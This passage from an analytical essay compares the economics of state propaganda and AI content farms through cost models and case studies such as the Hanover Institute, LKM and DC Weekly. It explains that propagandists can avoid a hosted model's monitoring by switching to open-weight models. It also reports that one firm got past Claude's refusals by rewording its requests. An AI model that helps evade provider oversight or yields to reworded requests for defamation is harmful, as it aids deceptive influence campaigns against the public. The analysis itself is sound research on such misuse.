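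Nearly all these limits reduce a farm's readers or income but do very little to reduce the number of pages it could publish. A commercial operator stops adding pages when the next one won't earn back its cost, and that may be far below the number its software and staff could handle. A government doesn't have to stop there, so *f* probably understates how much a government could publish with the same equipment.

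### What the same text would cost a propagandist

Musser's model compares the cost of having people write propaganda with the cost of having a language model draft it. The model covers short social media posts, though the method also works for articles. Musser took the wages and workloads from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll operations between 2014 and 2022, and used studies of programmers to estimate how quickly people can review machine output.

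| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| *L* | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| *α* | How many times faster a person can generate and review a post than write one | 2 to 10 |
| *IC* | Computing cost of one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | 0 to 1 |

The cost of one usable post depends on who does the work:

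- A person writes it: *w* ÷ *L*
- A model drafts it and a person approves it: (*w* ÷ (*α* × *L*) + *IC*) ÷ *p*
- A model writes it and nobody checks: *IC*

In the second formula, the part in brackets is the cost of producing and reviewing one draft. Dividing by *p* accounts for the drafts the reviewer throws away. If half are usable, the propagandist pays for two drafts to get one post.

These estimates use values close to the middle of the ranges: a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 posts written per hour, review six times as fast as writing, and one cent of computing per draft. A post written by a person then costs about 36 cents. An AI draft costs about seven cents, including six for the reviewer's time. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, a finished post costs a little over nine cents.

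The model is worth using when the second formula gives a lower figure than the first, which happens when *p* exceeds 1 ÷ *α* + *IC* × *L* ÷ *w*. With the middle values, that threshold is 19%. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and got an average threshold of 25%, with 95% of the results between 12% and 51%. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about *α*. If reviewing a post is only twice as fast as writing it, at least half of the model's drafts have to be usable.

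Even an unreliable model can save money, and a highly reliable one can cut the cost of content by up to about 70%. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, a model with 75% usable output would save around $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

These savings apply only to content. Musser notes that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its content, and that propagandists may ignore the savings anyway. A department whose standing depends on the size of its staff has little reason to adopt a tool that makes half of that staff unnecessary.

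### Why monitoring has a weak effect

A company that hosts a model can detect propagandists and close their accounts, which raises their costs. Musser accounts for this by adding *λ*, the chance that any one draft leads to detection, and *P*, the cost of each detection, which he sets at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. The cost of a usable post from the hosted model becomes (*w* ÷ (*α* × *L*) + *IC* + *λP*) ÷ *p*.

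Monitoring can deter a propagandist from using a hosted model if the only alternative is to write by hand. If 75% of the model's drafts are usable, the propagandist should switch to writing by hand once the chance of detection reaches about 4% per draft. Below 0.1%, monitoring adds a negligible cost.

An open-weight model changes this, because its developer cannot monitor it. Let *p*₁ be the usable share from the hosted model and *p*₂ the share from the open one. Leaving aside the cost of setting up the open model, the propagandist stays with the hosted model only while

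*λP* < (*w* ÷ (*α* × *L*) + *IC*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ *p*₂

The right-hand side is the extra reviewing that the worse model would require. When the two models are nearly as good as each other, it is close to zero, so even very light monitoring makes the propagandist switch to the worse model. After that, better monitoring doesn't raise their costs any further.

If the open model is 90% as reliable as the hosted one, a detection chance of roughly 0.2% per draft is enough to make a propagandist switch to it, and monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. Without an open model, monitoring can add up to about $3.5 million. In a later check, Musser gives $740,000 for two models that are even closer in reliability, at 75% and 70%, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives about $100,000 at his average values. A switching threshold of 1%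 per draft would fit a much larger gap in reliability, such as 84% against 50%.

Setting up an open model costs money, so a small campaign may still be cheaper to run on a hosted service. Musser assumes that $600 of additional training makes an open model as good as a hosted one. If the hosted service detects one draft in 1,000, the open model becomes cheaper after about 130,000 posts. A farm producing 6,000 articles a day would pass that number in just over three weeks, although articles and posts are not strictly comparable.

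### What has changed since 2023

Machine-written text has become much cheaper since Musser collected his figures, but even free text would lower his average threshold only from about 25% to about 20%, because nearly all the cost is the reviewer's time.

Models also write much more reliably now, and Manach says that their output is getting harder to recognise. This too has a limited effect on cost, since raising *p* from 75% to 95% would increase the saving from about 70% to about 76%. Even if the text were free and every draft perfect, somebody would have to read each post, which at Musser's average values costs a fifth as much as writing it. A propagandist's *p* may have risen less than a farm's, because the companies that host models train them to refuse some political requests that an open model would carry out.

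How well monitoring works depends more on the gap between hosted and open models than on price or reliability alone. For routine articles and short posts, that gap is probably small by now, and Musser found monitoring least effective when the gap is small.

### Why a farm can skip the review

Skipping human review saves more. In the example above, an unreviewed post costs one cent, and a reviewed one costs more than nine. Musser's figures for training a new model show the same difference on a larger scale. A state that spent $4.6 million to build its own perfectly reliable model, but still paid people to review its output, would need around 410 million posts to recover the money compared with adapting an open model. If the new model ran without any human help, the state would recover the money after 10.7 million posts compared with writing them by hand.

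Content farms can make this saving because almost any page can carry advertisements. AutoBait's articles earned money even though they are often nonsense when read closely. A false story may do better than a true one. Discover has recommended AI articles announcing that banknotes would disappear from France in October 2025 and that somebody had found a giant dodo-like predator under the Antarctic ice, and these were successes for the site owners. In Musser's terms, a farm's *p* is close to 100% because its standard for "usable" is low.

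A propagandist usually needs each article to support a particular position. An article that supports the wrong side, or invents a quotation that a politician can easily deny, may do more harm than good, and the client may ask why it was published. Mistakes can also reveal the operation. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's refusal messages as tweets, a mistake that a reviewer would have caught quickly.

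Musser notes, however, that full automation may work well for a campaign meant only to distract people, since the quality of each post hardly matters. He connects this with research on Chinese government posting, which aims more at changing the subject than at winning arguments. A state that only wants to distract people can operate just like a content farm.

For other states, review slows publication but doesn't prevent it. If checking an article takes five minutes, checking the French site's 6,000 articles a day would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's range for Russian troll wages, their pay would total roughly $1 million a year.

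## What states pay for similar content, and the firms they hire

In 2026, LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, ordered work worth $1 million from Piro, a New York media company. The best-known result is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like an American think tank and answers questions about Israel in long reports. Governments rarely publish what they pay for this kind of content, but Piro had to disclose its contracts under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law for people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments. Its case therefore allows a fairly direct test of step 2, the premise that a state has at least a spammer's money, tools and skill.

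### The Hanover Institute

Hanover published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August 2026, totalling more than 560,000 words. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) summarises the Guardian investigation that produced the count. Almost every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?" The reports have a neutral tone and many citations, but they consistently soften criticism of Israel. The Guardian found 20 reports stating that no court has issued a final verdict on accusations such as genocide or apartheid. A single 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments appears 454 times across 88 reports.

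A language model almost certainly wrote most of this. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* describes a test in which the AI detector GPTZero flagged 11 of 12 reports as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. For 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, reporters ran three reports through another detector, Pangram, which classified everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. Both samples are small and detectors make mistakes, but the volume of text is also evidence of machine writing. Hanover released 73 reports, totalling almost 354,000 words, on 12 and 13 August alone. Writing that much in two days would take nearly 90 people, each producing 2,000 words a day.

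Piro may have worked more slowly than those dates suggest. The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) is dated 26 June, with an update dated 6 August, and the related reports on the same page are dated 25 and 26 June. If these dates are genuine, Piro had about seven weeks to produce the 124 reports, an average of two or three a day.

Whether Hanover is covert depends on how a reader comes across it, because someone who gets its material from a chatbot may not see the line at the foot of each page that shows who paid for it. That line names Piro, LaPam and Havas Media, the French advertising group whose German branch is the middleman between them. Piro also files the reports with the US Justice Department. The Jerusalem Post found that Hanover declines to call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral" because of who funds it. But the institute names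 no researchers and gives no address, and the Guardian could not find it as a legal entity in any jurisdiction. A NewsGuard analyst told Responsible Statecraft that it was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank".

Hanover's reports don't belong in *U*, a state's covert output, because Piro disclosed its client, but they are still useful evidence of what a state pays for machine-written political content. Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024) cites a New York Times report that the same government, through Israel's diaspora ministry, also funded a covert online campaign aimed at US lawmakers. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied it.

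### What one report cost

Piro's million dollars came in two work orders: $900,000 for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" in April and $100,000 for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" in the summer. Spread over 124 reports, that is about $8,100 each. AutoBait's longest slideshows cost less than $2.25 each, so by this estimate Israel paid roughly 3,600 times as much per page as a spammer.

The true gap is much smaller, because most of the money was for video. The budget is in the first work order, which Piro attached to the form on which it registered, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026).

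| Item in the $900,000 order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Video production, including crew, on-camera talent and editing | $400,000 |
| Audience research, strategy and scripts | $190,000 |
| Outside measurement and analytics | $100,000 |
| Distribution advice and evaluation | $95,000 |
| Creative direction and production oversight | $80,000 |
| Advice on media channels | $35,000 |

This order doesn't mention written reports. The second fits Hanover much better, since it covers research, editorial work and distribution of factual content about Israel on behalf of the Foreign Ministry. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* also notes that US records from August describe the articles as part of a $100,000 campaign. If the second order paid for all 124 reports and nothing else, each one cost $806.

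Even that is probably too high, because Piro seems to have published more reports after 14 August. 404 Media observed about a dozen new ones every few days, and Piro was still filing informational materials on 4 September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's register, although some of those filings may be copies of earlier reports. At the pace of the first nine days, Piro would have published about 840 reports over the two months of the second order, at $119 each.

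| Assumption | Cost per report | Compared with AutoBait's $2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders, 124 reports | $8,065 | 3,584 times |
| Second order only, 124 reports | $806 | 358 times |
| Second order only, 840 reports | $119 | 53 times |
| Model-generated text alone, at GPT-4's 2023 price | $0.36 | about a sixth |

The first three rows are still not directly comparable. A Hanover report averages about 4,500 words and cites sources, whereas an AutoBait slideshow is a set of short captions under AI-generated pictures. For the study of explainer videos, Piro's researchers had a model read 36 transcripts, and they say they then checked its findings and read the surviving quotations by hand. If they did, the study took more work than a slideshow.

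Responsible Statecraft reported that Piro had received $900,000 for its work, but The Jerusalem Post points out that the filings don't prove that Israel paid either order in full, or that either was exclusively for Hanover. The Post dates the second order to 20 July and 404 Media to 20 June. The June date would fit the earliest reports better, but the Post's account is more detailed. If July is right, Piro may have paid for the earliest reports out of the first order, in which case $806 is a little too low for the first 124.

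At GPT-4's old price, all 560,000 words would have cost about $45, so nearly all the money in the second order must have paid for something other than generating text. Some of it probably paid for expertise. Hai Tran, a digital strategist, registered as Piro's subcontractor that July for a flat fee of $50,000, half the value of the second order, although the filings don't connect Tran to Hanover specifically. Piro sells a service it calls "AI Story Optimization", meant to influence how chatbots describe a client. LaPam also works through intermediaries. It hires Havas, Havas hires Piro and Piro hires subcontractors, and each company presumably keeps a margin. The owner of a content farm doesn't have to consult a client or share the budget with anyone.

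For this money, Israel got fewer pages than a busy farm publishes. At its pace in those nine days, Hanover would have published about 410 reports a month, compared with 15,000 pages for a farm at the cautious value of *f*. Hanover's reports are long, so word counts give a fairer comparison. It would have published about 1.9 million words a month, and the farm, with 800-word articles, about 12 million. Nothing suggests that Piro couldn't have produced more, but LaPam was buying a think tank that people would believe was real, and they wouldn't believe in one that published 500 reports a day.

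### Clock Tower X

Israel has spent far more on Clock Tower X, an American company led by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. Its original contract was worth $6 million, according to Truthout's *Israel Has a New $6M Plan to Flood Gen Z Platforms*. The company had to tailor at least 80% of its content to young audiences and get at least 50 million impressions (appearances on a screen) a month. The contract also provided for websites that would affect how chatbots talk about Israel, or "GPT framing results".

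In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement with Havas for seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. Responsible Statecraft puts the whole contract at $46.5 million. If both figures are right, earlier agreements account for the other $15 million.

The new agreement gives no price per page. It describes the seven payments only as "Digital Advertising". Clock Tower X told the Justice Department that it was supporting a national campaign against antisemitism. Much of the money probably goes to whoever sells the advertising space. Content farms are among the sellers, so a government that buys through programmatic auctions could fund a few of them by accident.

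One monthly payment would pay for 2 million of AutoBait's longest slideshows, or more than four years of wages for the 63 reviewers in the earlier example, who could check 6,000 articles a day. The company's known websites are tiny by comparison. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* reports that the sites published hundreds of pages' worth of articles in the weeks after Israel and the United States began striking Iran. Like Hanover, the sites disclose that they work for Israel.

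So the money in step 2 is not in doubt, at least for a government as rich as Israel's. But Clock Tower X shows that a state's spending is a poor guide to its output. At $2.25 a page, $31.5 million would buy 14 million pages, while reporters have described only hundreds. Both companies' contracts set aside large sums for things that a farm either doesn't need or gets free from Google, such as strategy, production and an audience.

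### A system that Russia's security service never received

A government can also pay for software and get nothing that works. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes a project called PAUK, Russian for "spider". Micord, a little-known technology company in Kazan, was building it for the Federal Security Service (FSB). The client was the FSB's Second Service, which deals with terrorism and which earlier investigations have linked to the surveillance of opposition figures.

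PAUK was supposed to collect reports from news sites and Telegram channels so that officers could rate them, edit them and put them into daily briefings for the FSB's leaders. Officers would also have had a chatbot that searched these reports together with material from closed sources. Its answers could include a person's phone number and licence plate. The FSB planned for 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later, and it gave Micord a year and a half of its briefings for training and testing. Micord gave up on the project in autumn 2025.

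This is evidence against the assumption that states can do whatever small firms can. Micord also seems to have had experience with official work, since journalists used the same leaked files to investigate Russia's digital military registry and classified Defence Ministry systems. But the FSB wanted PAUK to read the news, handle restricted records and give officers correct answers about real people. A content farm only has to publish news, and it can earn money even if nearly all of it is wrong. We can therefore infer fairly little from PAUK's failure about whether the same contractor could have built a content farm, as a freelancer did for 404 Media.

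The project's choice of tools does support step 2. Micord planned to use Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, along with other American software. A contractor for a sanctioned security service could simply download these tools. Llama 2 was already old by the time the project ended, but it could write a passable news article.

PAUK is also only one project, and outsiders know about it only because hackers broke into Micord's systems in December 2025. Governments don't disclose their failed secret projects, so nobody knows how typical it is. Russia has other contractors, including the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that produces propaganda for foreign audiences. A government that wants a content farm can hire a firm that already runs one instead of commissioning new software from a company like Micord.

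### LKM Company's newsrooms

LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fabricated news sites, is the clearest known example of such a firm. Anthropic found that LKM registered the sites' web addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but they shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single account.

The agency ran the sites much as a spammer would. Its software prompted Claude to write articles of a fixed length and format, each with three or four links to other pages on the same site to improve the site's search ranking. Some articles were new. Others were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant, and the bylines named fictitious reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on and promoted the articles.

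Anthropic concluded that LKM took whichever political side a customer was paying for. LKM had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different readers, added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and no single political programme would explain that list.

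The Congo articles are the best clue to a particular customer. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. The network published 318 articles on Congo, most of which favored the Congolese government's position on Rwanda and on mineral deals. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts also had links to Congo.

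Anthropic thinks one or more customers with a stake in the conflict may have paid for the articles. The Congolese government is an obvious suspect, but Anthropic found no sign that any government directed the work, and a mining company or political party could have had the same interests. LKM might even have written the articles as a sample to attract customers.

The network started in mid-2025, and Anthropic shut down its access sometime between December 2025 and August 2026, so its 8,913 known articles average between 600 and 1,800 a month. A single byline on one of the French farms has appeared on more articles than that in a week. LKM spread its articles over many countries and languages and also put effort into the fake accounts, which a customer may value more than extra pages.

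### A platform for Malaysia and a marketer in Kenya

The Istanbul company behind Malaysia Pulse, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, offered customers more than articles. It presented its product as a defence against disinformation, but in its own documents it advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". With Claude's help, the company built a system that used census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, with particular attention to race, religion and royalty. It also managed about a thousand fake X accounts and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

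A content farm has none of these things apart from the news site. A government that could copy a spammer's pages but lacked the accounts and local data could, in principle, have rented them from BBS. It is unclear whether any government did. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, but this doesn't show that the prime minister or the government asked for them. BBS also tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Some of its dashboards recorded millions of views, but these are BBS's own numbers, and Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread to real communities.

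BBS depended on Claude, which refused some of its requests outright, including one connected with a dossier that Claude had identified as political defamation. BBS responded by rewording its requests. A customer of such a firm gets its skills but also its weaknesses, including the risk that an AI company closes the firm's account.

In Kenya, a marketer who went by "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer" used the same method for politics and retail. The marketer had Claude write posts in batches of exactly 50 that sounded like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Posts for Kenyan retail brands followed an identical template, with a link in every fifth post.

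Anthropic found no government involvement in the Kenyan campaign and does not know who ordered it, though the posts favoured the ruling coalition. The operation was very small and stayed on a single platform, but it shows how little a firm has to change when it takes on a political client. The marketer decided on the topics and the message first, then used Claude to produce the posts in volume. Someone who studied only the method could not have told the political work from commercial work.

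### Chinese publicity firms

Private firms were running fake news sites for political purposes before language models lowered the cost of writing articles. In early 2024 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed a network of at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries across Europe, Asia and Latin America. It named the network PAPERWALL and traced it to Shenzhen Haimaiyunxiang Media, a Chinese public relations firm. Most of the pages were commercial press releases or stories copied from real local outlets, and a small share were pro-Beijing articles and attacks on the Chinese government's critics.

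Later that year, Google grouped this firm with three others under the name GLASSBRIDGE. Since 2022, Google had blocked more than 1,000 of the four firms' sites from its news features and Discover, an average of about 250 per firm. That is comparable to the larger commercial networks in France, where a few publishers have more than 100 sites each. These firms are better support for step 2 than Hanover or Clock Tower X because they promoted a state's views at that scale. Google could not say for certain who was paying them, but their similar political content suggested a shared customer.

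In the cases Anthropic has disclosed since, firms in other countries do similar work, using a model for much of the writing. PAPERWALL's operators mostly copied articles, while LKM could rewrite each story for a particular country and political side. A Turkish company was behind Malaysia Pulse, which disguised Chinese state articles much as PAPERWALL's sites had. The site also disguised Russian state material, so its choice of articles is poor evidence that China was paying.

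### Renting a farm

Governments can buy the skill in step 2 from firms like these. By the earlier estimate, the average French AI news site earns about $43,000 a year from advertising, so its owner should be willing to publish a client's material for a year for somewhat more than that. At that price, Israel's $100,000 order would pay for about two such sites, and a single month of the Clock Tower X contract would pay for about a hundred. Even quite a poor government could afford $100,000.

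These prices don't include a premium for risk, which could be large. A farm that takes political work may lose its AI accounts, its place in Google's results and its ordinary advertisers. Some owners would refuse at any price. But a government needs only one owner who agrees, and Anthropic reports that commercial operators now produce political content for any paying customer, including those who couldn't build an operation themselves.

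If a firm can publish 15,000 pages a month, any one of ten governments could hire it to do so, but all ten could not each get 15,000 pages in the same month. *C* ≥ *f* therefore holds for each government separately, but multiplying *f* by the number of governments doesn't give a minimum for their combined capacity. A firm could quickly generate more text to meet the extra demand, but established fake accounts and websites that people already visit are much harder to multiply.

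Hiring a firm also creates more ways for an operation to be exposed, because more people know about it and keep invoices, contracts and chat logs that can leak. The FSB's plans became public through its contractor's servers. But the firm also stands between the work and the client, which Anthropic notes gives clients plausible deniability. In the LKM case, investigators traced the work to the agency but no further. Hiring a firm may therefore make an operation easier to find but the government behind it harder to identify. *O*, the output attributed to states, could then fall even as investigators find more operations.

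### One network in two totals

The LKM network is a real example of the counting problem that arises when a firm may have both commercial and state clients.

| How an analyst counts the LKM network | Commercial articles | State articles |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is commercial | 8,913 | 0 |
| A government paid for the Congo articles only | 8,595 | 318 |
| All of it is a state operation | 0 | 8,913 |
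| It appears in both totals | 8,913 | 8,913 |

On present evidence, the first row is correct, because nobody has shown that any government was a client. The second row is hypothetical. If it were true, counting all 8,913 articles as the government's would overstate its output by a factor of 28. PAPERWALL has the same problem on a larger scale, since most of its pages were press releases and copied news that had nothing to do with Beijing.

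The overlap doesn't affect the use of *f* as a minimum for capacity, since a government can rent that capacity whoever the firm's current clients are. It is a problem when someone compares the two totals, for instance to argue that commercial spam is ten times as large as state propaganda, or that one is growing faster than the other. A comparison of NewsGuard's March list with a count of state-linked sites would have included the 358 Storm-1516 sites in both totals. Removing them from the list leaves 2,648 farms, some of whose owners may have unidentified government clients.

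## Whether mass-produced text gives a state what it wants

A government can hire a firm to publish thousands of pages a month, but step 4 of the argument also requires the pages to be useful to it. A content farm's owner doesn't care who reads the pages or what they believe afterwards. A government usually needs particular people to believe or do something, such as Armenians who could vote on 7 June 2026 or members of the US Congress deciding on aid to Ukraine. If only one reader in a hundred is in the target group, the government gets nothing from the other 99, whereas a content farm would earn money from them too.

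### Distribution as the bottleneck

Propagandists may always have had enough text but too few readers. When language models were new, researchers from Georgetown, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that covert operations would become larger and more convincing. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy think such expectations were largely overstated, because the operations they reviewed had grown without getting better. Falsos Amigos, a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that very likely operated from China, used AI to summarise and translate articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. This was meant to hide the articles' source, but some thumbnail images still showed CGTN's logo. Russia's Doppelgänger operation got little response outside communities that already supported the Kremlin.

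Producing articles at lower cost gains a state nothing if nobody reads them. DiResta gives the example of a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to mass-produce articles. This is good evidence that AI helps with production, but not that anyone read the articles. The Burke Institute's posts had little reach, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

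Volume could still help if people see the same claim many times, because repetition tends to make a claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses how generative AI could strengthen campaigns that rely on this effect. But the same person has to see the claim more than once, so the effect also depends on distribution.

Some operators seem to have noticed the problem. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that trains software to identify covert accounts, compared pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It found that the operators were making their accounts behave more like people rather than flooding the platform.

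But the evidence for a bottleneck is probably biased towards failures. Researchers can review only the operations they find, and a network that leaves CGTN's logo on its thumbnails is easier to find than a competent one. They also judge success mainly by visible engagement, such as shares and comments, so an article that nobody shares but that a chatbot repeats would look like a failure.

### A YouTube network with 1.8 billion views

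AI-made material can reach a very large audience when a platform recommends it. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, describes 26 channels that post political news in English and Russian. Language models write the scripts, artificial voices read most of them, and five channels use artificial newsreaders. The videos mix real news with invented events, such as the complete destruction of the port in Mykolaiv, Ukraine. The channels have nearly 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views.

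One channel accounts for over a billion of those views, more than half the total. The other 25 have roughly 800 million combined, an average of about 32 million each. Audiences vary widely, though. The smallest channel has 13 subscribers, and some videos have fewer than ten views.

Lifetime views also include everything a channel showed before it became a content farm. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab thinks somebody may have repurposed the older ones in 2025. It doesn't say how many views they had by then, or whether the largest channel is one of them. If the largest channel got its billion views before it was repurposed, the AI-made news has at most about 800 million, and fewer if other old channels also had many earlier views. If the largest channel started in 2025, nearly all of the 1.8 billion views could belong to AI-made videos. Even a tenth of the total would exceed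 the 120 million views that the pro-China network Shadow Play had collected.

DFRLab names no sponsor and could not determine whether the operators received any money from the advertisements that ran on the videos. But their choice of subjects looks commercial. In the summer and autumn of 2025, several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan, then switched to Ukraine at about the same time, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab thinks this pattern fits operators testing which conflicts drew the most engagement. A government that wanted to influence Armenia's election in June 2026 would probably not have dropped the subject the winter before.

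The network is therefore an exception to the bottleneck, but a state would find it hard to copy. Its operators can make many cheap videos, use YouTube's recommendations to find out which ones succeed, and change subjects to suit viewers. A state can do the first two, but it usually has to reach a particular audience on a particular subject.

### A few stories, heavily promoted

The Russian operation Storm-1516 gets most of its known audience from a small number of invented stories. NewsGuard (2026) counted 34 false claims that the operation had spread about France and Germany since January 2025. They appeared in 175,000 posts and articles and drew 274 million views on X, or about 8 million per claim. NewsGuard says Storm-1516 is reportedly an offshoot of the IRA, whose known American audience in 2020 was tiny by comparison. The comparison is imprecise because one person can account for many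 views on X.

In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) present an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who have measured what such stories do to public conversation. In what Linvill and Warren call narrative laundering, operators invent a story and place it online. They then use influencers to pass it to communities that are likely to believe it, until ordinary people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

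Researchers studied 11 stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his family had supposedly bought. Each story contained a word, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", that almost nobody had used in connection with Zelenskyy before. The researchers could therefore track each story by measuring what share of the X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained its word. That share was close to zero before each story appeared and averaged 8% in the week afterwards.

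This figure is impressive, but it measures attention rather than belief. It includes posts that mock the Cartier story and posts by the influencers who spread it, since both contain the word "Cartier". The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, which may have been more successful than most. Linvill argues that attention can be enough, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they think.

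So a state may want attention after all, as a farm does, but for a particular story, and it often pays to get it. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) found that before Hungary's 2026 election, Storm-1516 used influencers who were probably paid, as well as commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files in which the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow propaganda firm, tracked how these stories performed. According to the files, a story about apartments in Dubai got 86 million views, including 10 million from 19 "project contractors" who shared it, and a story about a French villa got 10.6 million, including 2 million from 17 contractors. The SDA has an obvious reason to exaggerate these figures, but if they are right, each view from the contractors' posts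 brought four to eight more from other accounts.

The villa story was about Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia and its leaders. The campaigns reached millions of social media users, yet Pashinyan won the June election decisively. They might have reduced his margin, but they did not produce the result Russia wanted.

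### What DC Weekly's articles were for

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, suggests why an operation would publish thousands of articles besides its invented stories, even if a dozen of those stories can do so much. The BBC and researchers at Clemson exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) had collected a nearly complete copy of it before then, which they used in *Generative propaganda*.

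Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly mostly copied articles from partisan sites such as The Gateway Pundit and from the Russian broadcaster RT, often changing little except the name of the outlet. It then began using a model, apparently OpenAI's GPT-3, to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers know this because the published text sometimes included notes generated by the model, such as a reminder that the article took a cynical tone towards NATO. The site's operators also used the model to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use. Wack and colleagues compared the site before and after the switch to AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

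After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months. Its output had slowed considerably in the two months just before the switch, so comparing against those months would have made the increase look larger.

The subjects also changed. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article dealt with each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

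*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article that deals with topic *i*. Entropy is zero if an article covers only one topic and rises as it spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics. The researchers interpret this as broader coverage, but the site as a whole did not necessarily cover more topics. A separate test found much more coverage of guns and crime. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 explains some of this increase, but the increase remained after the researchers allowed for articles that mentioned Israel or Ukraine.

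To test persuasion, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, and analysed 880 participants' answers. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above its baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings were almost identical, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (*p* = 0.513).

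The survey largely followed the method of *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda. With some human editing, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the foreign propagandists' original articles.

These results show that AI increased output without making the articles noticeably less effective on readers. They are weaker evidence of whether AI writes as well as a government's own staff, because the earlier articles were copied from other outlets. The study also gave participants an article to read, whereas real readers had to find the site. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of people working on the site.

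DC Weekly averaged only about 94 articles a day, or 2,900 a month, even though it used AI for part of the period. That is about a fifth of the cautious value of *f*, but the site probably didn't need more articles. Wack and colleagues think the ordinary articles served mainly as a backdrop for the invented stories, making the site look like a busy newsroom to anyone who followed a link. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated one of the invented stories, about yachts that Zelenskyy had supposedly bought.

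A state can therefore use cheap text as camouflage, but only at a rate that people would believe, as with the Hanover Institute.

### Why chatbots may make volume valuable again

A page with no human readers can still reach people if a chatbot repeats its content. The chatbot may find the page through a web search, or a developer may include it in a new model's training data. Researchers call deliberate attempts to exploit either route "LLM grooming". The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that 60% of web searches end without a click. People who read only the generated answer may never see that it came from a site with no audience.

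Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, points out that when a chatbot repeats a false claim in a private conversation, there is no post to flag and no engagement to measure. This weakens the evidence for the bottleneck.

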